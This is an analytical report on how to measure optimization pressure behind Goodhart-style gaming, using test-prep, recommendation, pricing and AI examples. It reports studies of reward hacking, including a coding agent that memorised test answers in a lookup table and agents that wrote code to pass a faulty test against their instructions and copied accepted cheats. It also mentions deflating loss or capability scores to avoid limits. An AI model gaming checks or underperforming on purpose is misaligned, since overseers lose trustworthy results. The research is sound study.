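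Eleven other countries also had unusual trends, including Indonesia, Russia and Colombia, and all of them had introduced direct or indirect rewards for citations. Belgium, Croatia and Sweden used citation indicators to evaluate universities but had no unusual trends. Baccini and Petrovich suggest that the difference depends on how directly the incentive affects an individual researcher's career and pay. This is plausible, and it would mean that selection strength should be measured for individuals rather than institutions. But they identified the unusual countries before examining their policies, and did not examine the other 38 in the same detail, so they cannot say how often strong individual incentives leave citation habits unchanged. They do not claim to have shown causation.

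None of these studies quantifies selection strength itself. They make before-and-after comparisons or compare stronger incentives with weaker ones. Calculating a selection differential for the first round, which drew 59,148 applications, would require citation counts for all applicants, including those who did not qualify. But the ministry withdrew most of the data 60 days after the committees' decisions and left only the lists of successful candidates online.

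## Computing power spent on optimization

Computing power, like selection strength, measures effort, but it counts the resources used to raise a metric rather than the reward for raising it. It looks like a convenient horizontal axis because machines do a growing share of the work to raise scores, clicks and sales, and their operators can log how much computation each job takes. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation such as an addition or multiplication.

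### What to count

Computation can act on a metric during training, at each use, or continuously. A company that sells test-preparation software first trains a model. The software then searches each time a pupil uses it, for example by drafting 20 practice sheets and keeping the one it predicts will raise the pupil's mark most. Other systems act on a metric continuously, as when a video site ranks its videos to maximise watch time, an airline's pricing program adjusts fares to maximise revenue, or an advertising network picks the advertisement most likely to produce a sale.

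Training is the hardest of these to assign to one metric. Suppose the company builds on a general-purpose language model that took 10^25 FLOP to train, and one in a million of that model's uses concerns the test. An accountant could assign the test a millionth of the training, or 10^19 FLOP. An accountant could also assign it all 10^25, because every pupil who uses the software benefits from the full training, much as every patient benefits from all of a doctor's education. No accounting rule determines which figure is right.

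A country's total AI computation is a poor measure of the computation aimed at the test. The total could double because of drug research without any effect on schools, or a test-preparation company could use ten times as much computation without visibly changing the total. More detailed accounts would help only if they used the right categories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the company wants the public to be able to track. That allocation concerns the development of more capable models, so it would not show how much computation customers direct at any particular metric.

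Outside estimates of training compute can also be far off. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), an Anthropic co-founder disclosed that most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, far less than outsiders had assumed.

Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation. The research organisation Epoch AI calls this software efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year, a company that used the same amount of computation each year would have the equivalent of nine times as much after two years, but its position on the axis would not change. An analyst could multiply computation by an efficiency factor, but a factor estimated from general AI benchmarks may not apply to software for raising test scores.

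### Diminishing returns to search

In the simplest search, best-of-n, the test-preparation software drafts n lesson plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted effect on the score. If the predicted effects are independent and normally distributed, the best draft beats the average one by the following amounts.

| Drafts (n) | Best draft (standard deviations above average) | Added by the last tenfold increase | √(2 ln n) |
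|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.97 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.73 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.61 | 4.29 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 0.53 | 4.80 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 0.48 | 5.26 |

The pattern follows from how rarely drafts land far above average. The probability that a draft lies more than t standard deviations above average is roughly e^(−t²/2), so about n × e^(−t²/2) of the n drafts should lie above t. The best draft should be near the level that only one draft is expected to exceed, where n × e^(−t²/2) = 1. Solving for t gives √(2 ln n). This is somewhat too high because the approximation leaves out a factor of about 1/(2.5t), but the proportional error shrinks as n grows.

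If every draft takes the same amount of computation, each tenfold increase in computation improves the best draft by less than the one before. Moving the best draft from 3 to 4 standard deviations above average multiplies the number of drafts needed by about 40, and moving it from 4 to 5 multiplies that number by about another 110.

The shape of an overoptimization curve depends on the scale of the computing axis. If half of the variance in the predictions is error, pupils learn on average half of what the software predicts. The gap between predicted and actual learning is then 0.77 after 10 drafts, 1.62 after 1,000 and 2.43 after a million. On a linear axis that runs to a million drafts, two-thirds of the final gap appears in the first thousandth of the width, so the curve rises steeply and then flattens. On a logarithmic axis, those first 1,000 drafts take up half the width, and the gap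 grows at a gradually slowing rate. For best-of-n search, a logarithmic computing axis is also close to a KL axis, since the KL distance grows with ln n.

These figures are for independent drafts. Drafts that resemble one another bring smaller returns.

### When returns do not diminish

The square-root pattern holds when every candidate comes from the same distribution, but many optimizers build on their earlier results. Suppose an optimizer runs six rounds of ten drafts, with each later round starting from the previous winner and its drafts varying as widely as the first ones did. Each round adds 1.54 standard deviations, so the 60 drafts gain 9.2. Drawing all 60 in a single round would gain only 2.3, and matching the six rounds that way would take more than 10^19 drafts. Real searches soon run short of useful variation, but until then gains can grow in proportion to computation rather than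 to the square root of its logarithm.

An optimizer can also find a strategy that was absent from the original distribution. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on large programming tasks. One agent, asked to write a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run), produced a 2,900-line table that matched the test inputs to memorised answers. Extra computation may bring only small improvements until an agent finds such a trick, at which point the score can jump.

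Heavy-tailed distributions are also an exception. If the probability of a score above t is 1/t³, the best of n draws grows with the cube root of n, so 1,000 times as many draws make the best score about ten times as large.

### Model size and sudden shifts in behaviour

An early experiment suggested that greater capability can widen the gap abruptly. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used reinforcement learning to train agents in four simulations, with nine imperfect proxies in total. They defined optimization power as the range of policies an agent can effectively search. They varied it mainly by changing the number of parameters in the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the simulation.

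| Simulation | Agent's task | Proxies tested | Cases where true reward fell as networks grew | Cases with a sudden shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Drive some of the cars on a highway | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID | Set social-distancing rules for a population modelled on Austin, Texas | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid | Fly a plane in an Atari video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose | Give insulin to a diabetic patient | 1 | 1 | 0 |

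In the clearest case, cars had to merge onto a busy highway. The target was a short average commute, and the proxy was a high average speed. Smaller networks learned to merge the cars by slightly slowing the other traffic. Networks above a certain size stopped the merging cars on the ramp. Average speed rose because most of the cars were on the main road and no longer had to slow down, but the cars on the ramp never reached the highway, so the average commute became much longer.

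Two of the other failures are more debatable. In the COVID simulation, larger networks tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. They scored badly because the true reward also counted the political damage from acting before an outbreak was visible. In the glucose simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but gave more insulin, and the true reward measured the patient's expected expense. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit would pay for about 4,200 units. Many doctors would call both outcomes successes. The count of five failures in nine therefore depends on how the researchers defined the true reward.

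Pan and colleagues also varied optimization power in three ways that did not involve network size:

- Longer training in Riverraid raised proxy and true reward together at first, then lowered the true reward.
- Finer control of the cars' acceleration left the proxy roughly constant while the true reward fell.
- More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, left the proxy about the same and slightly lowered the true reward.

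With finer control and with more testing, the gap widens while the proxy barely rises, so a plot of the gap against the proxy's rise would be nearly vertical. The Riverraid result also depends on what is varied. When the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, true reward did not fall as networks grew, but it fell with longer training on what appears to be the same proxy.

Pan and colleagues worried that sudden shifts leave little warning, so they tested detectors that measure displacement by comparing an agent's actions with those of a smaller, trusted network. A detector based on the average Jensen–Shannon divergence gave a bad policy a higher alarm score than a good one 89 per cent of the time in a traffic bottleneck simulation, but only 45 per cent of the time in the COVID simulation, below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

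Researchers still use these simulations, for example to test a remedy for reward hacking in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). The simulations also show how much a better optimizer can get from the same amount of search. In *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026), a method that uses a language model as the optimizer needed significantly fewer trial runs than standard reinforcement learning on the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks. On traffic and glucose, it also found substantially better policies within the allowed number of runs. Measured by trial runs alone, the language model would appear to apply less optimization pressure, but that count omits the large amount of computation already used to train it.

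### Larger models and longer searches

Work on recent language models complicates the idea that more capability means a larger gap. Zhao and colleagues gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a simple file reader to an entire operating system. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. The researchers held back a second set that checked the same features in combination, as a real user would use them. They measured the gap as the difference between the two pass rates.

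Nearly all the agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap was smaller for models that did better on MMLU, a general knowledge test, but even the strongest models had one. Longer searches did not remove it, and the worst cases often became worse as the search went on. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had gaps of about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search strategies that Zhao and colleagues tried. Codex, OpenAI's agent, had its largest gap under a strategy that always kept the version with the best visible score.

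Using more computation to train a stronger model may therefore shrink the gap, while using it to run a weaker model for longer may widen it. This comparison is indirect because MMLU scores don't measure computation, but the possibility of opposite effects is a serious problem for any axis that adds training and search together.

The results probably differ from those of the 2022 experiment because Pan and colleagues' networks learned only from the proxy, while the coding agents also had a written description of what the user wanted. A stronger model can make better use of that description.

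The design of the reward matters as well as the size of the model. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the rate at which models exploited an improved reward fell from 25.5 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 11.9 per cent at 32 billion. A cruder reward still favoured the wrong behaviour at the largest size.

The same rise and fall can occur within a single model's training. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on programming problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. Its score on those tests reached 0.86, while its score on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 around step 100 and then collapsed to 0.12. Questioning the model at each stage showed a more gradual change. Before cheating became frequent, the model got better first at judging whether a solution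 was correct, then at predicting whether the tests would accept it, and then at explaining how to exploit them. Cheating that looks sudden on a plot may therefore have measurable precursors, which partly eases Pan and colleagues' worry about a lack of warning.

How suddenly the true reward changes also varies between models. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), true reward dropped when cheating began in two models but only levelled off in two others. Identifying when cheating starts also involves a choice of thresholds. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried 12 pairs of thresholds for each training run and used the most common starting point, which varied substantially with the type of bias built into the proxy.

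Experiments in *SimHack* (2026) give the most direct reason not to expect cheating to start at a fixed amount of computation. Changing the model's size, the number of attempts it made at each problem or the learning rate (how far each training step changes the model) shifted when cheating began. A higher learning rate takes no extra computation per step, so one run can start cheating while another that has used the same amount of computation has not.

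### Ranking and recommendation systems

Recommendation systems use computation to optimize a metric across a whole society. Pan and colleagues cite research finding that YouTube's emphasis on watch time harmed users' satisfaction.

A simple model illustrates how extra computation might increase watch time. A video site scores 100 candidate videos for each visitor and shows the one with the longest predicted watch time. For a given visitor, actual watch time varies between videos with a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and its correlation with the prediction is 0.5. If both are normally distributed, the highest of the 100 predictions is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the visitor watches the chosen video for 2.51 × 0.5 × 2, or about 2.5 minutes longer than an average one.

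| Change | Computation | Extra watch time per video shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 2.5 minutes |
| Score 1,000 candidates instead of 100 | 10× | 3.2 minutes |
| Use a larger model that raises the correlation to 0.6 | 10× (assumed) | 3.0 minutes |
| Serve ten times as many visitors | 10× | 2.5 minutes |

A video recommender could use ten times as much computation by serving more visitors, searching more videos for each recommendation, or using a larger model to predict watch time. Serving more visitors puts no additional pressure on each choice of video, so computation per decision is a better unit than total computation. It still combines the other two changes, which could affect satisfaction differently. A wider search brings in more unusual videos, for which predictions may be least reliable. A larger model predicts watch time more accurately, but it may partly learn how to keep people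 watching videos they later regret.

The company could measure these effects itself by leaving a random group of visitors on the old system, giving other groups different amounts of computation per ranking, and comparing watch time and satisfaction survey answers across the groups. Plotting the results against computation would give an overoptimization curve.

Company accounts cannot replace such an experiment. If a company's spending on data centres rose by 50 per cent and its advertising conversions by 5 per cent, dividing 5 by 50 would not give the return on computation aimed at conversions. Some of the spending could have gone on chips for other products or to serve more users, and a new shopping feature could have raised conversions.

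### Perplexity as a yardstick for AI

A unit of computation produces more capability each year, so some AI researchers would rather measure the capability itself. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI developers and a basis for safety standards. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.99 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.7, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens.

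GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses were measured on a dataset of OpenAI's internal source code, according to Cornelißen's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026).

OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, then suggested perplexity as the measure for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be or who would check that developers respected it.

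Perplexity has one clear advantage over computing power because it reflects improvements in algorithms. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) quotes an employee of the AI evaluation organisation METR who, speaking personally, preferred perplexity to computation alone for roughly this reason. The blogger also notes that scores depend on the text used and on how each developer divides it into tokens, which makes companies difficult to compare.

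Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as the basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's version of a general capability index. Faisal gives the figures:

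| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A rule forbidding losses below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. This is strong evidence against using loss alone, because the models that don't fit the relation between loss and capability are OpenAI's own.

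Kaplan also argued that developers could easily game the number. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, he said a developer could adjust training so that the loss looked worse without weakening the model, with almost no downside. If the loss were measured on source code, for example, a company might hold some code back until a later stage of training.

A limit on loss could increase the pressure on other proxies. Kaplan expects developers would respond with more reinforcement learning. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic uses thousands of environments for this training and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss along with capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Gaming several measures at once is harder than gaming one, though a company could also hold down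 its model's score on a capability test if a high score would delay the release.

Goodhart's observation about the money supply also applies to measures of pressure. Developers had good reason to lower perplexity and measure it accurately while it was a research statistic, but a limit would give them a reason to make it look high. Similarly, if the education ministry capped the computing power of test-preparation software, companies could adopt more efficient algorithms, run their programs abroad or hire human tutors. Recorded computation would fall, but the pressure on the score would not. The ministry could trust the companies' records more if their only use was to plot the gap against computation.

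## The number of optimizing agents and the share that adopt

A ministry that cannot measure how much computing power companies use to optimize for its test could instead count the people, firms and programs trying to raise scores. This count is the number of optimizing agents, and the adoption share is the count divided by the total number of agents in the field. If 1,000 of a country's 2,000 schools coach for the test, the count is 1,000 and the share is 50 per cent.

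The number of schools that coach and the share that coach are easy to confuse because both rise when an existing school starts to coach. They can move in opposite directions when the total number of schools changes. If 1,000 of a country's 2,000 schools coach, and the country opens 2,000 more of which 500 coach, the number of coaching schools rises to 1,500 while the share falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent.

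### Counting copies

Software agents are harder to count than schools. Suppose a tutoring company runs a million copies of one language model. They could count as a million agents, because each copy works with a different pupil and keeps its own notes. They could also count as one, because they all have the same parameters and tend to make the same mistakes. If each of 400 schools gives its copies different instructions, 400 is also a reasonable count.

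Published research has the same ambiguity. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each "agent" is a session in which a model submitted work, and an agent that worked for several rounds is counted once per round. Two of the experiments therefore contribute 10,391 agents to the total, although only 2,700 took part in them. Counting each of those 2,700 once would reduce the total to about 12,400. The sessions used six different models, and one of them, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, accounts for four-fifths of the sessions.

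Which count is useful depends on how the agents affect the metric. The differences among their searches matter if they are searching for ways to raise it, but if they imitate one another, it matters whose work each agent sees.

### Correlated searches

Suppose 1,000 agents each produce one plan for raising the test score. If the plans are independent and their effects are normally distributed, the expected effect of the best plan is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, as in the earlier calculation for best-of-n search. Agents that share training data or textbooks will produce similar plans, which lowers the expected effect of the best one.

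If every pair of agents has a correlation of r, each agent's result can be written as

result = √r × (shared part) + √(1 − r) × (individual part),

where both parts have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The shared part is the same for every agent, so choosing the best agent cannot improve it. Only the individual part benefits from the choice, and the gain from the best of N is therefore √(1 − r) times what it would be for independent agents.

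| Number of agents | Gain if r = 0 | Gain if r = 0.5 | Gain if r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | 1.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 3.44 | 1.54 |

At a correlation of 0.9, 1,000 agents gain about 1.02 standard deviations, about as much as four independent agents, and a million agents gain as much as ten independent ones. The tutoring company's million copies could therefore add less search than a dozen teachers working independently.

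Correlation also changes how discoveries are distributed. Suppose an agent finds a trick for inflating scores only if its result is more than 3 standard deviations above average, a chance of about 1 in 740. Among 1,000 independent agents, the chance that at least one finds the trick is 74 per cent, and usually only one or two do. If the agents are perfectly correlated, the chance is only 0.135 per cent, but then all 1,000 find it at once. The average number of agents that find it is 1.35 in both cases. Counting the agents therefore doesn't show whether a few schools will regularly cheat or whether the field will almost always be honest but very occasionally have every school cheat at once.

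An analyst could estimate r by giving many agents the same problems and measuring how much of the variation in their results is shared. The estimate would apply only to those problems and instructions, since a company can make its copies search more widely by giving them different starting points.

The best plan makes little difference to the national average if only one school uses it. If 1,000 schools each follow their own plan, the average gain is zero. If they all copy the best one, it is 3.24 standard deviations. Adding agents increases pressure on the whole field mainly when agents can see and copy what works.

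### Rivalry

More agents can also mean more rivals. A standard model of contests shows why the effect is hard to read from a count. Suppose N schools compete for a prize worth V, and each school's chance of winning is its own effort divided by everyone's total effort. A school gains by making more effort until an extra unit costs as much as it adds to the expected prize. When all the schools are alike, this gives

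effort per school = V × (N − 1)/N².

When two schools compete for a prize worth 100, each puts in 25 units of effort, for a total of 50. Ten schools put in 9 each, for a total of 90, and 100 schools put in 0.99 each, for a total of 99. Total effort rises with the number of schools but never exceeds the value of the prize. Each school puts in less as the number grows, because its chance of winning falls.

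Adding rivals to this contest makes the gap in a school's results smaller if the gap depends on how hard that school coaches. Adding them makes the gap larger if the schools' efforts add up, as when they all lobby for an easier test. The effect also depends on the number of prizes. If the ministry gives one prize for every ten schools, adding schools in groups of ten leaves competition much as it was. Braganza's simulation used 100 agents and varied the fraction that lose rather than the number of rivals.

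### Cheating in teams of AI agents

Vaid's experiments provide the best evidence on whether the number of agents matters or only what they see. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code that returned the wrong answer. Passing the visible tests is the proxy, and correct code written within the rules is the target.

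Working alone, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put it in teams of 4 and 16. Each team shared a record of the code submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated.

A further experiment traced this result to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to group size. The sentence said that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated when it was removed from their instructions.

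Another experiment tested size more directly. With nothing in the shared record, none of 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and only 2 of 159 did in teams of 256. What the agents saw made far more difference. In the original teams, 94 per cent of agents that saw an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

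| Accepted cheats in view | gpt-5.6-luna | gpt-4.1 | gpt-5.6-terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| 1 | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| 3 | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Most of the increase came with the first cheat. The response also varied between models. Claude Opus 5.5, made by Anthropic, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Putting more copies of it on a team would increase the number of agents without adding any cheating of this kind.

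Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to study how cheating spreads. Each agent saw six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

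That comparison alone would be weak evidence that exposure causes cheating, because nobody assigned the cheating neighbours at random after the first round. The experiments with the shared record are stronger evidence, because Vaid chose what each agent saw. Together, the comparison and the experiments make exposure a much better candidate for the horizontal axis than the number of agents.

Even so, exposure has limits as an axis. On a second problem, the planted cheater had no imitators, and all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The same exposure can also have different effects depending on what comes with it:

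- When an AI reviewer labelled nearly every cheat as rejected, 59 of 172 agents that saw one still cheated.
- A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat reduced copying from 96 to 68 per cent.
- After a teammate's warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated if the cheat in the record had no label, but 82 per cent did if it was marked accepted.

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying, which would apply to different kinds of exposure. An accepted cheat may work as permission, which fits the effect of the labels. A cheat may also provide a working method, which fits the copying of rejected cheats. For example, a head teacher who hears that another school has altered its marks learns that some schools get away with it, while one who receives that school's spreadsheet also learns how to do it.

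The number of agents still affects whether anyone cheats in the first place. If each agent independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of inventing a cheat, the chance that at least one does is 0.7 per cent in a team of 7, 23 per cent in a group of 256 and almost 100 per cent in a group of 10,000. Whether the cheat then spreads depends on how many agents see it. If 1 per cent of agents cheat, an agent that sees the work of six random others has a 6 per cent chance of encountering a cheat, however large the population is, while one that sees the work of 255 others has a 92 per cent chance.

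A ministry could measure exposure by asking head teachers whether they know of a school that raised its results by questionable means. The answers would be less reliable than a log of which files an AI agent opened, but they would measure the cause of copying more directly than a count of schools would.

These experiments used one kind of task, with a single faulty test per problem, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. They don't show how often cheats arise or spread among AI agents in real companies.

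### Group size in naming games

Group size can matter when agents have to agree on something, even if they are copies of one model. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) uses a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words. Both gain points if the words match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers its recent turns, and the whole group usually settles on one word.

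To simulate large groups, Flint and colleagues recorded how likely each of four language models was to choose each word for every possible memory, then drew the agents' choices from those probabilities. The outcome was more predictable in larger groups. With GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended in "African" rose from 63 per cent to 100 per cent as the group grew. Chance early choices can determine which word wins in a small group, but they average out in a large one, where a slight tendency in how the agents respond to their memories decides the result.

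The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A group of copies can behave differently from any of its members, so a million copies cannot always count as one agent.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measures how likely an agent is to hold an opinion given how many others in its group hold it, for groups of 20 to 500 agents. The relation had the same shape at every group size, and the majority's influence stayed constant or grew slightly in larger groups. Group size therefore adds only a little information once the share holding an opinion is known.

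Neither study involves a proxy that agents could game. They show that the number of agents can affect how certain a collective outcome is, but they don't measure how far a metric has moved from its target.

### The unit of adoption

The adoption share depends on the unit counted, and the choice of unit can change the figure several times over. Suppose a country has 100 large schools with 2,000 pupils each and 900 small schools with 200 each. Sixty of the large schools and 40 of the small ones use a test-preparation program in one lesson out of every 20. The adoption share is then 10% if it counts schools, about 34% if it counts pupils at those schools, and about 1.7% if it counts pupils' lessons, assuming every pupil has the same number of lessons.

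| Unit | Adoption share |
|---|---|
| Schools | 10% |
| Pupils at schools that use the program | 34% |
| Lessons, weighted by pupils | 1.7% |

All three figures are correct. The share of schools is suited to studying how practices spread between head teachers. The share of pupils shows how much of the national average the program could affect. The share of lessons comes closest to measuring how much the program does.

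The share of businesses that adopt also depends on what is counted. In Germany, the two largest petrol brands, Aral and Shell, together own or supply a little over 25 per cent of stations but sell about 41 per cent of the fuel, according to figures in a 2021 draft of *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* by Assad, Clark and colleagues. If only those two brands adopted a pricing program at all their stations, it would cover about a quarter of stations and two-fifths of sales. It could make an even larger share of pricing decisions, because software can change prices more often than a person does.

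The measured adoption rate depends as much on the definition of use as on the unit counted. A survey of businesses can count firms that use AI to produce their goods or services, or firms that use it for any purpose, including advertising and office emails. The broader definition always counts at least as many firms, and a change in the question's wording can look like a surge in adoption. A firm that tries a chatbot once counts the same as one that lets software set all its prices, unless the survey also measures the extent of use.

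### Pricing software at German petrol stations

The location of adopters matters as well as their share. The clearest evidence comes from German petrol stations, mainly from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024). Pricing software became widely available to these stations in 2017. It is designed to maximize profit by learning from costs, sales, local conditions and competitors' prices.

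Profit can be seen here as a proxy for how well a station serves drivers, because in a competitive market a station usually earns more by attracting them with a lower price or better service. If stations raise their profits by competing less, the proxy goes up and drivers are worse off. Assad and colleagues measured this through margins, the difference between retail and wholesale prices.

Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software. However, German stations have had to report every price change in real time since 2013, so the researchers could look for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary of the version accepted for publication, Clark and Ershov (2023) list four signs of adoption:

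- how many times a day the station changes its price;
- how quickly it responds to competitors' price changes;
- how it responds to changes in the price of crude oil;
- how it responds to local weather.

A station counted as an adopter if its largest breaks in at least two of these measures came within the same four weeks. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017, when the software became widely available.

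Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station with an unusually good manager might both buy the software and earn higher margins. The researchers therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether a given station would adopt, because a brand's head office may subsidize the software for reasons unrelated to any one station's circumstances. The resulting estimate is that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent on average. It assumes that brands which promoted the software did not change their pricing in other ways at the same time.

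The average combines local markets with very different results. Stations with no local competitor gained nothing from adoption. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, and then by almost 40 per cent compared with markets where none did. In fully adopted markets, stations became more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price increase. A station that expects its rival to match every cut has little reason to cut its price, so this pattern is consistent with the software having softened competition.

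Suppose that every market has two stations and that full adoption raises margins by 40 per cent. The effect is a step when plotted against local adoption share, with no rise at 0 or 50 per cent and a rise of 40 per cent at 100 per cent. Its shape when plotted against national share depends on how adoption is spread across markets. If stations adopt independently, the fraction of markets in which both have adopted is the square of the national share. The average rise in margins then follows a smooth curve that steepens as adoption spreads, from 1.6 per cent at a national share of 20 per cent to 10 per cent at 50 per cent and 26 per cent at 80 per cent.

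Other patterns of adoption give other results at the same national share:

| How half of the country's stations adopt | Markets with full adoption | Average rise in margins |
|---|---|---|
| One station in every market | 0% | 0% |
| Stations adopt independently | 25% | 10% |
| Both stations in half of the markets | 50% | 20% |

National share is therefore route-dependent. Local share is a better measure, but it is not enough without the number of stations. A station with no local competitor has a local adoption share of 100 per cent as soon as it adopts, but its margins do not rise. Margins rise only where there are at least two local stations and all of them adopt.

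The estimate of adoption depends on the definition. In the 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues used three signs of adoption instead of four, one of which was the average size of price changes. About 30 per cent of stations then counted as adopters, and the average rise in margins was 9 per cent. In two-station markets where both stations adopted, the rise hardly changed, at 38 per cent. This makes the finding for those markets more convincing than any single figure for national adoption.

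The draft also treated each postcode area as a market, so a station just across a postcode boundary would not count as a competitor, although drivers can easily reach it. Some stations classed as non-adopters may have used software that left no clear break in their prices. If so, some markets that look half adopted were fully adopted, which would tend to make the measured difference between half-adopted and fully adopted markets too small.

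The researchers could not see which program each station used, so they could not tell whether two adopters had bought the same one. If one supplier's software sets prices for every station in a town, counting one agent may make more sense than counting two or three. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of pricing software, partly because the appropriate policy depends on whether competing stations use the same program or different programs that learn to cooperate. They say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the software companies or brands.

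### Critical mass

The petrol stations had a threshold at 100 per cent of a very small market. In larger groups, a minority can sometimes change what everyone does. The best-known experiment, reported in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018), placed 194 people recruited online in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in random pairs and tried to give the same name to a picture of a face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not.

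Each group soon settled on one name. Centola and colleagues then added people who always used a different name. In groups where this committed minority made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. Where it made up 25 per cent or more, most of the others switched. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent and the smallest to succeed was 25 per cent. One pair of groups had different outcomes even though their minorities differed by only one person.

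A simple model predicted this threshold, the share of committed people needed to overturn a convention. In the model, each person remembers a number of recent meetings and uses the name most likely to match the next partner's. With a memory of 12 meetings, the threshold is about 24 per cent in large populations. Longer memories raise it, because each new meeting then counts for less. Population size hardly affects it between 20 and 100,000 people. Share is clearly a better measure than number in this setting, because 250 committed people would easily overturn a convention among 500 people but not among 100,000.

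Centola and colleagues did not expect 25 per cent to apply everywhere, and experiments with language models support their caution. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with 24 or 48 copies of a model and two possible names. They started each group with full agreement on one name, then added agents that always used the other.

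The critical share of committed agents needed to overturn an established name ranged from 2 per cent to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which name was already in use. In a group of 48, 2 per cent is one agent. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents sometimes abandoned the established name without any committed agents. Groups tended to settle more easily on one of the names, even when a single agent with no memory showed no preference. A committed majority could therefore fail to overturn that name, even though a small minority could overturn the other.

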